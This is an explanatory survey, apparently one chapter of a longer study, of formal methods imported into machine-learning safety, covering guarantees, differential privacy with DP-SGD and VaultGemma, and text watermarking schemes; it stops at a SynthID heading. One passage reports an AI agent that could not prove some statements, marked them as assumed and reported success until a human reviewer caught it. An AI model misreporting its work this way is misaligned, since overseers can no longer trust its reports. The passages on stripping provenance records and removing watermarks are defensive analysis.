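# Formal methods from other engineering fields in machine learning safety: which came into use and which did not

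## The five source fields and how to tell whether a method paid off

Machine learning safety is the study of how to prevent harm from computer systems that learn from data. Much of its everyday work is testing, in which people try a system on many inputs and count the bad results. Engineers in several older fields, such as cryptography and aircraft engineering, can often do better than that for their own systems by stating a claim exactly and backing it with a proof, a calculation or an argument that follows a fixed code. "Formal method" here means any such method, though computer scientists usually use the term more narrowly, for proofs about programs and chips.

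Researchers have tried for more than a decade to bring such methods into machine learning, and some have changed fields themselves. The US National Science Foundation called for proposals on safe learning systems in 2023 and 2024. Most of the investigators it chose came from control theory, formal methods or the engineering of computer-controlled machines, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop they attended. The methods in the following sections come from five fields: cryptography, formal verification, control theory, reliability engineering and game theory.

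### The five fields

Cryptography protects messages and data against people who want to read or forge them. For most of its history it was a craft. Designers judged a cipher by how complicated it looked, and someone eventually broke it. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, say it became a science through three practices: defining security exactly, stating every unproven assumption, and proving that the scheme meets the definition if the assumption holds. Their general definition is that a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". It does not specify the adversary's strategy, because nobody can foresee it. The field earned its reputation on the internet, where its schemes protect payments and private messages from strangers with strong motives to attack them.

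Formal verification uses mathematics to check that a chip or program behaves correctly in every case, while testing covers only the cases someone tried. In the classical approach, which *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) outlines, the designer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. An algorithm then decides whether every possible run meets the specification. The field earned its reputation in hardware. *Trusting Computations* (2012) described the verification of hardware designs as routine, while compilers and operating systems were still research topics. The effort required limited its use elsewhere. For example, seL4, a small operating-system core, took about two person-years to build and about twenty to verify.

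Control theory is about keeping a physical system where it should be by repeatedly measuring it, comparing the measurement with a target and correcting the difference. Thermostats and autopilots work this way. A typical safety proof defines a "safe set" of states, such as the heights and speeds at which a drone cannot hit the ceiling, and shows that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. The proof needs equations for how the machine moves. Control theory is most established in aerospace and robotics, where engineers already combine it with learned components. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, describes the combination as practical for many real-world systems but lists verification among the things that modern learning methods make harder.

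Reliability engineers estimate how often parts fail and arrange systems so that a failure does little damage. Safety engineers start from the accident they want to avoid and work back to the conditions that could cause it. Both fields became known for their work in aviation, nuclear power and the military. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for the integrity of submarine hulls. The Navy has lost one submarine at sea since the programme began, the USS *Scorpion*. It was not certified under the programme because the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Much of the work in both fields consists of structured argument and careful records, with few theorems. Their best-known product is the safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated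 use in a stated setting.

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Economists built the field's practical reputation by designing auctions, especially the radio spectrum sales that began in the 1990s. Unlike the other four fields, game theory was not developed to keep machines safe. Its theorems concern idealised players with known goals, and machine learning researchers have used it mainly to set up training and to divide credit among the inputs to a decision.

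### What these methods meet in machine learning

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. These multipliers make up most of the network's parameters, also called weights. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

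These values come from training, which starts with random ones and repeats a small correction many times. Take a toy network with one parameter, *w*, which predicts *w* times *x*, and one training example in which *x* is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2. The error is −4, and its square, 16, is the "loss", the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to *w*, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so a slightly larger *w* would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, the new value is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the prediction rises to 3.6. The next step brings it to 4.56, and further steps approach 6. Real training corrects all the parameters at once in this way, over a huge number of examples.

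A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. A program produces an answer by running the network repeatedly, adding one token each time. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

A neural network is ideal for proof in one respect, since its developer can inspect every parameter and the arithmetic follows fixed rules. But no parameter corresponds to a line in a design document, and training examples take the place of a document listing the correct output for each input. An engineer can write "the drone stays below the ceiling" as an inequality, but nobody knows how to do that for "the chatbot gives no help with a crime". *Science of Safe AI* found no single definition of safety to work from and reported that verification tools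 scale badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that a specification holds whenever the listed assumptions hold. It can fail in its specification, its assumptions or its proof, and a flaw in one can go unnoticed when the other two are sound. The weight limit posted on a bridge is a familiar example. It comes from a load rating, which US federal regulations (eCFR) define as the analysis that determines what traffic load a bridge can safely carry, based on its plans and on measurements from inspections.

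On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed with a bus and four cars on it, falling about 100 feet into a park and injuring at least four people. The bus weighed about 22 tons, which was under the posted limit of 26 tons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the 2014 load rating behind that limit. It found that a correct rating would have been below 3 tons, which would have required the city to close the bridge.

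One error was a false assumption. The engineers took the asphalt to be 3 inches thick, as an inspection report had recorded, and it was nearly double that, so the bridge was carrying much more of its own weight than they allowed for. The other errors lay in the calculation. The engineers rightly treated the rusted bracing between the legs as useless, then used a buckling factor that is correct only for legs with working bracing. They also spread the metal lost to corrosion evenly along each leg, as if a leg with holes in it were merely a little thinner all over. (The NTSB's report at one point calls all three errors "assumptions", and the border is not sharp. But anyone could have measured the asphalt, whereas the other two are mistakes in reasoning from known facts.)

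The NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania* (2024) attributes the collapse mainly to the city, which for years left recommended repairs undone while a steel plate in one leg corroded. The faulty rating kept the bridge open during that time but did not cause the collapse, and it had never covered that plate.

A specification fails when it leaves out the thing that goes wrong. On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Even an accurate weight limit for lorries does not cover ship strikes. The NTSB (2025) put the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship strike at almost 30 times the accepted threshold. The bridge was older than the rule that requires designers to consider ships, and its owner had never calculated the risk.

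Software guarantees also fail where the specification is incomplete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and a verification tool checked. The tool proved all 49,280 required statements, but the software still had defects. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields when deriving the encryption keys. The opening exchange with another program seemed to work, but the first encrypted packet failed. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so none of the proofs covered it. Cryptography students make a simpler version of this mistake when Katz and Lindell ask them to define secure encryption. Many begin with "no attacker can find the key", but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message in plain text meets that definition.

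Assumptions about the attacker can fail too. Some encryption schemes with sound security proofs were used on smart cards, and attackers worked out the keys by measuring the cards' power consumption. The proofs were correct, but their threat model, the statement of who the protection is against and what they can do, did not include an attacker who could measure power. Mathematical assumptions can also be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though no production system depended on it. More seriously, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, another AI developer, announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Any security argument that relied on the affected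 mathematics had been weaker than it looked from the start.

Errors in the proof itself are probably the rarest kind wherever a computer checks each step, but they still happen. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) warns that proof-checking programs have bugs and that people give them wrong input. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully claim, at most, that certain design errors are far less likely in a "verified" chip. One of Philipp's agents, unable to prove some of its statements, marked them as assumed and reported success, and a human reviewer caught it.

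As machines take over the proving, more of the risk moves to the specification and the assumptions. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Its example is a small software library with a correct proof that a test program won't crash when it opens a data source, reads once and closes it. But any program that reads twice can run past the end of the data. A blog post on recent cryptographic results, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), adds that judging whether a theorem is worded correctly often still takes human experts.

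Guarantees also differ in strength. A worst-case guarantee covers every input within stated limits. A probabilistic guarantee permits failures up to a stated rate. It suits large and uncertain systems better, but it can miss rare events and usually depends on assumptions about which inputs will occur. A guarantee about one component, however strong, covers only that component. Kroll and colleagues make this point most strongly, arguing that accidents such as Chernobyl came from interactions between parts that worked as their designers intended. This is a good reason not to treat a proof about a model as a proof about the product around it, but a weaker reason to do without the proof.

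### Two scales: use and benefit

Each transfer gets a place on two scales. The level of use has four steps:

1. Paper: researchers have published the method, perhaps with code, and nobody else relies on it.
2. Maintained tool with outside users: someone keeps the software working, and people other than its authors run it.
3. Part of a product or decision: a company ships the method, or an organisation uses its results to decide something.
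4. Required by a law or standard.

The best evidence that a method helps is a comparison of the harm that occurs with it and without it. A documented decision that changed because of the method, such as delaying a release or repairing a flaw, also counts. A better score on a research benchmark is weaker evidence, since the link between the score and any harm is usually a guess. The number of users is not evidence that a method helps.

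Load rating is on the top step of the first scale because federal rules require it, but it did not prevent the collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge. Pittsburgh then had its bridges rated again. The new ratings led to lane restrictions on two bridges and contributed to the closure of a third, the Charles Anderson Bridge, in February 2023. The method and its legal status had not changed, but this time the ratings were right and people acted on them.

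Adoption and evidence of benefit can also differ for more general reasons. Organisations adopt methods to satisfy a regulator or a customer, and staff can end up treating the risk paperwork as the goal. Kroll and colleagues apply the phrase "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" to much of the auditing and documentation of AI models. A method can also be useful before many people adopt it. OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and its partner Theorem, found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries while trying to prove that test programs for them never crash. Those bugs are worth knowing about even if no maintainer reads the proofs. Serious accidents are also rare, so a method may prevent one without producing any measurable evidence. A low mark for evidence of benefit therefore means that nobody has shown a benefit, though there may be one.

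### Techniques, ideas and vocabulary

Some transfers bring over a working technique, such as the predictive safety filter from control theory. The filter uses a model of the machine to look ahead from each action a controller proposes, and overrides the action if it would leave no safe way to continue. The calculation is the same whether a human engineer or a neural network designed the controller. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) notes that such filters already protect some AI systems, but that a general transfer is difficult because control methods depend on explicit mathematical descriptions of the system.

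Other transfers adopt an idea without its mathematics. A company testing a chatbot might define the adversary as a cryptographer would, by deciding that an attacker can send any thousand messages but cannot see the parameters, and then pay testers to try whatever they like within those limits. This may well improve the testing, but it doesn't come with a theorem.

Sometimes a field borrows another field's terms without its methods. Some safety researchers complain that AI developers do this with terms from safety engineering. A rough test is whether anyone would have to work differently if the borrowed term were deleted. If a model called "verified" went through the same checks as before the term was adopted, only the term was borrowed.

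A sound technique can fail in a new setting that lacks the conditions that made it work. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX 8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

### What a comparison of ten cases can miss

The public record makes transfers look more successful than they are, because a researcher who spends a year on a method that does not work on neural networks often publishes nothing, and abandoned tools are harder to find than maintained ones. Secrecy has the opposite effect. AI companies do not publish everything they use, so a method that seems to exist only in papers may be running inside a product. No one knows how far these two errors offset each other.

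The selection of the ten cases also favours methods with enough of a public record to judge. The cases can suggest what helped or hindered a particular method, but their success rate is not an estimate of how often such transfers succeed in general.

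## Differential privacy: limiting what a model can remember about one record

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a calculation. A record might be one person's census form or one page of text. When a model is trained with differential privacy, the limit also applies to everything the model later writes, because the training data affects its output only through the parameters. This matters because language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, including names and phone numbers.

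### The 2006 definition

Differential privacy comes from work on databases, in which a trusted server holds sensitive records and answers questions about them. Dinur and Nissim showed that someone who can ask unlimited questions can rebuild almost the whole database unless the server adds a great deal of random noise to each answer. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues presented at a cryptography conference in 2006, then showed how much noise a given question needs.

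The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record can change the true answer. If the question is how many people in the database smoke, changing one record changes the count by at most 1, however large the database is. The server adds noise whose average size is the sensitivity divided by ε (epsilon), a number the server's owner chooses. With ε at 0.1, the noise averages 10 people, which hardly matters in a count of a million but obscures a count of five. Every answer uses up part of a total ε, called the "privacy budget".

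Dwork and her colleagues could not adopt the usual cryptographic standard of leaking practically nothing, because a database that leaks practically nothing about each person can't produce useful statistics. They allowed a small leak and looked for the right way to measure it. One of their examples is a server that picks a person at random and publishes that person's whole record. It exposes somebody every time, yet by a standard cryptographic measure it is nearly safe, because changing one record in a large database barely alters the overall probabilities of what the server publishes. Their definition instead compares the probability of each output with and without a given record, as a ratio. The server fails this test because it can't publish a record that isn't in the database.

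If a study shows that smoking is linked to heart disease, anyone can make a better guess about a particular smoker's health, even if that smoker never took part. By design, differential privacy does not count this as a breach of privacy.

### What ε and δ mean

Machine learning uses a slightly looser version with a second number, δ (delta). As Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) state it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

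Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

for all datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. Here M(d) is the result of running the procedure on d, for example a trained model. Pr is a probability over the procedure's random choices, and e is the constant 2.718. S can be any group of results that an attacker might care about, such as all the models that complete a certain phone number correctly. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference at all, and a larger ε allows a larger difference. δ is a small extra allowance. It should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, because at that value the server that publishes a random person's record would pass.

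Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a developer trained on a particular record. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, anything the attacker observes is at most e², or about 7.39, times as likely if the developer used the record as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the observation multiplies the odds by at most that factor, raising them to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 7%. This limit holds for any attack, whatever else the attacker knows.

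The ceiling rises quickly with ε. At ε = 8, a value common in research papers, the same 1% suspicion could in principle become 97%. Real attacks often fall well short of the ceiling, but then the protection comes from the weakness of the attacks, and the theorem adds little.

Unlike most encryption, differential privacy does not depend on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 therefore leave its proofs intact, though software that uses it still needs a good source of random numbers. (Randomised smoothing, a way to certify image classifiers that the section on formal verification of neural networks covers, reuses the same mathematics.)

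### Training with DP-SGD

To apply the 2006 recipe directly to a neural network, a developer would train it normally and add noise to the final parameters. But nobody has a good estimate of how much one example can change those parameters, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues, who did the work at Google, limited each example's influence during training instead. Their method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step goes as follows:

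1. Choose a random batch of examples. Each example has the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient, the slope that tells training which way to move the parameters, separately for each example. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of σ times C, and divide by the batch size.
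5. Move the parameters, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running account.

The toy network in the previous section had one parameter, *w* = 1, and one example with a gradient of −16. Suppose the batch contains three more examples, with gradients of −3, −2 and 1. Ordinary training averages all four to get −5 and, with a step size of 0.05, raises *w* to 1.25. With C = 4, DP-SGD cuts the −16 to −4, which makes the total −8. It then adds noise, which has a standard deviation of 4 when σ = 1. If the noise is 2.4, the total becomes −5.6, the average is −1.4, and *w* rises to only 1.07. Noise above 8 would have moved *w* in the wrong direction. But no example can contribute more than 4 to the total, and noise of that size is common, so it can hide any one example's contribution.

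The noise stays the same size however many examples are in the batch. In a batch of half a million, the signal the examples share is much larger, so the same noise distorts it far less. This is why private training needs very large batches.

A training run has thousands of steps, and each leaks a little information about the data. Much of the 2016 advance was a better way to add up these leaks. Abadi and colleagues treated the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio in the definition, as a random quantity. They tracked a set of statistics that describe its spread and can be summed across steps, then converted the sums into a single ε at the end. For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier theorem gave an ε of 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26. The better proof lowers the ceiling on a 1% suspicion from about 99% to 3.4% without any change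 to the training run.

The threat model assumes that the attacker has the model's parameters, knows how the developer trained it and may even control all the other training records. This assumption suits models whose parameters anyone can download.

### VaultGemma

For years researchers used DP-SGD on fairly small models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied why it is hard to use on larger ones. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, then fitted curves to predict the results of other combinations. For a given amount of computing, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for the best ordinary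 one.

With records from 100 million people and ε = 1, the gains from more computing also level off, at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Further gains require more people's data or a looser ε. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a model of one billion parameters optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

Google used an extended version of these results to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it released openly in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, an earlier open model. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, for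 a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. A standard recipe for models trained without differential privacy uses about 20 per parameter. The final loss was within 1% of the scaling laws' prediction, which is good evidence for those laws at this size.

The percentage scores below compare it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

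| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
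| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, put the model level with ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 was six years old and scores higher on three of the six tests they share. VaultGemma's result on ARC-C is close to what guessing would give on questions with four options. Its largest deficit against Gemma 3 is in general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rare information. (Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy does not account for the whole gap.)

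A model that has failed to learn a fact may also invent a false one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopaedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, the average share of correct claims was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of those articles existed. Ramesh and colleagues think the noise is partly responsible because it flattens a model's predictions, giving wrong continuations more of the probability.

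To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. It counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. VaultGemma produced neither, while all the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison produced some. So the test could detect memorisation, and private training reduced it.

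This kind of test can miss passages that a model produces only occasionally. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes a set of auditing tools, including a version of the test that estimates the chance that a model produces a passage at least once in *n* attempts. A passage with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

### Text that appears more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 and applies to a single sequence. If the same information appears in several sequences, their combined ε is 2 times the number of sequences. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report that the training mixture could contain up to seven copies of a document, though usually fewer than three, and that each copy counts as a separate record. Seven copies give an ε of 14, which allows a 1% suspicion to rise above 99.9%, so the guarantee offers practically no protection in that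 case.

This is partly desirable, because a model should learn that Paris is the capital of France from the thousands of pages that mention it. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. However, differential privacy cannot distinguish a well-known fact from a private phone number that appears on forty web pages in someone's email signature. Treating all of one person's text as a single record would help, and Sinha and McKenna recommend it where developers know which text belongs to whom, but developers usually don't know this for web pages.

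In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the memorisation test on harder material. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. They kept only passages whose opening has a single continuation in the collection, and excluded those a model could complete by repeating itself. VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of the same size from Meta, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

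Diwan and colleagues say that this does not breach the guarantee, which never covered repeated text. Google's result was therefore correct for a random sample of the training data, but "no detectable memorisation" is too broad a description of the model. The reduction of about 30% is harder to interpret because VaultGemma is a weaker model, and a weaker model might complete fewer passages even without privacy protection. Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is", and in two cases the answer matched a real person's details on the web. They note that this cannot show memorisation without access to the training data.

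Repeating a fact in the training data does not always make a model trained with DP-SGD learn it. Ramesh and colleagues used DP-SGD to train GPT-2 on invented facts. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even when each appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. The training set was small, so the added noise was large compared with the signal, and these figures do not carry over to a model like VaultGemma.

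### Where the method is in use

Phone keyboards are the classic example of a product that uses differential privacy. A model that suggests the next word learns best from what people actually type, which is highly private. Ramesh and colleagues cite 2023 work by Xu and others on training the language models of Gboard, Google's keyboard, with differential privacy.

Official statistics are closer to the original purpose of differential privacy. The US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census results. But Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that an order in June 2026 banned the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using statistical noise to protect people's privacy. Without noise to obscure small counts, an agency may have to withhold them. Census officials have conceded that the ban will prevent them from publishing some data,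 according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warned in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that health researchers could lose figures from the bureau's main annual survey.

Companies can also use DP-SGD for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on their own data. JAX-Privacy, Google's open-source library, has the best-documented maintenance of the available tools. It handles the clipping, the noise, the accounting and some of the auditing. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0 in November 2025 and said the library had already been used in production systems inside Google, without naming any. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha,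 2026), a conference talk given in June 2026, described the library as actively maintained and presented a workflow for companies that want to fine-tune on confidential data. Other libraries include Opacus, which is for PyTorch. Researchers are also trying the approach on programmers' assistants. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a code-completion model on private code, aiming to adapt it to one project without revealing the project's contents.

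No developer is known to have pretrained a frontier model with differential privacy. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open model to use it throughout pretraining, and frontier models are at least hundreds of times larger. A company is unlikely to have done it without saying so, because under the scaling laws it would have got a much weaker model for the same money, at a time when developers compete mainly on ability.

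### Is public training data private?

Most private training therefore starts from a model already trained on web data without privacy protection, and applies DP-SGD only to the fine-tuning. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) quote results that show the gain on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy with ε = 8. Starting from a model pretrained on four billion web images, it reached 86.8% with a much stricter ε of 1.

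Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling such models private. Their main example is Peter W., a real man who gave his phone number in a report to the government. The report ended up online, GPT-2 was trained on it, and the model can output the number. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages with an extremely strict ε, advertise the result as privacy-preserving, and still reveal Peter W.'s number to anyone who typed his name. Other people publish data by accident. One programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a coding assistant memorised it, and another user emptied the wallet. Tramèr and colleagues worry that people who suffer such leaks will stop trusting differential privacy even where it protects all the data.

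Legal scholarship offers them some support. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) argues that facts scattered around the web are protected in practice because they are hard to find, and that collecting them in one place removes the protection.

One reply is that the guarantee is accurate and the public needs to learn what it covers. Tramèr and colleagues answer that people find differential privacy hard enough to understand without having their data divided into two classes. Researchers who need public data for their methods give another reply. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) calls it "often reasonable" to assume that public text and images are available, but rarely so for tables of medical or financial records. This does not really answer the objection, because the paper defines data as public if using them consumes none of the privacy budget for the sensitive dataset, and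 by that definition Peter W.'s phone number is public.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubted that web data would help much with sensitive tasks, since researchers had mostly tested the approach on ordinary photographs and web text. Later evidence counts against this doubt, as a later version of their paper acknowledges. Models pretrained on web data and then fine-tuned privately have come close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays, although nobody compared them with models trained privately from scratch to show how much the pretraining contributed.

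The critics seem to be right about the label, and they don't dispute the mathematics. The guarantee for the fine-tuning data holds, and a company could avoid most of the problem by stating which data the guarantee covers. VaultGemma goes further and would protect someone like Peter W. if their number appeared in a single sequence, but this protection makes the model much less capable.

### Level of use and evidence of benefit

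Differential privacy is on the third step of the scale of use, part of a product or decision, because it is used in phone keyboards, official statistics and private training inside Google. Private pretraining of language models is on the second step at most. In July 2026, Google's page for VaultGemma, a model pretrained this way, showed 3,118 downloads in a month. Two US agencies may no longer use differential privacy, which shows that a method can lose users for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

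There is moderate evidence that differential privacy helps. The theorem rules out a large effect from any single record, and in tests VaultGemma memorised less than comparable models. But nobody has published a comparison of privacy leaks from products with and without the method.

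## Watermarks and digital signatures for AI-generated content

Developers can mark the text and images a model produces so that others can later check whether a machine made them. They can attach a digitally signed record of origin to the file, or use a secret key to hide a watermark, a statistical pattern, in the content itself.

Neither watermarks nor digital signatures can identify AI content in general, because each check finds only the marks it was built for. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram try to do so by looking for signs of a machine's style. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these detectors offer no guarantee about how often they label human writing as AI-generated. OpenAI withdrew its detector of this kind in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

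### Signed records of origin

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Camera manufacturers, photo editors and AI companies use it. When Anthropic's model Claude produces a picture, for example, Anthropic's software writes a short statement of origin and computes a fingerprint of the file, a number that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. The software signs both with a private key that only Anthropic holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that Anthropic signed the record and that the file has not changed since.

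Signature schemes have strong proofs. Even an attacker who has seen many signed files cannot produce a valid signature for a new one, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. (Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms in which they found weaknesses in December 2026, so it is unclear whether any C2PA signatures are affected.)

Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph doesn't need to forge a signature, because the signed record can be removed. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the things that strip the record from a file. Most legitimate files have no record either, so a viewer can infer very little from its absence. As Fernandez (2026) notes in *Filigrane IA*, a valid record doesn't show that the content is true. It identifies who vouched for the file but doesn't prove which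 model made it.

### The green-list watermark

Text needs another approach because people copy it out of files. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to seed a random division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.

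If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to be the next word and only "grey" is green, setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of "grey" by e², or about 7.4, so the model picks it 88% of the time. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9%, the same boost to a green alternative only lowers that to 99.3%. The watermark therefore builds up where several words are plausible and almost vanishes where one is nearly certain, as in much computer code.

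To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test as

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a writer who doesn't know the key should hit about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by √50, or about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 50,000 texts, if the tokens behave like independent coin flips.

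The disadvantage is that the method changes the model's probabilities. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect in short texts, but it also makes the model more often produce words it would not have produced without the watermark.

### Keyed sampling

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermark for language models in 2022 that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. A language model picks its words partly at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random numbers with ones computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens.

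For each candidate token, the key gives a number r between 0 and 1. If the model assigns that token a probability of p, the software computes r^(1/p) and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey". Across many different contexts, it still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, matching the probability the model assigned.

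The chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, and only someone with the key can see this. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the text. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text. In marked text, it is 1.5 where the model had two equally likely options and 1 where it had only one. If the model had two equally likely options for every token in a 200-token passage, the total would be about 300, roughly seven standard deviations above the 200 expected for unmarked text.

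The guarantee covers one response at a time. The same key and the same preceding words always give the same random numbers, so repeated answers to one prompt become more alike. Someone who collects enough of them could notice the similarity.

### The undetectable watermark

Christ, Gunn and Zamir closed this gap in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Under their cryptographic definition of success, no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the unwatermarked one, even if it can send as many prompts as it has time for.

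The construction begins each response with ordinary random sampling and tracks how unpredictable the text has been. Once the opening is so unpredictable that it will practically never occur again, the software passes the opening and the key to a function whose output looks random, and uses that output to choose the remaining words. Because each response has a different opening, the function's output also differs, and no pattern builds up across responses. The detector tries each possible end point for the opening and checks whether the words after it fit the function's output. The proof assumes only that functions of this kind exist, which is among the weakest assumptions used in cryptography.

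An undetectable watermark can't reduce quality in any way that an efficient test could detect. But the proof does not address whether someone can remove the watermark. In the basic version, changing one word of the opening destroys the watermark, because the detector then computes the wrong numbers.

### SynthID-Text and its trial in Gemini

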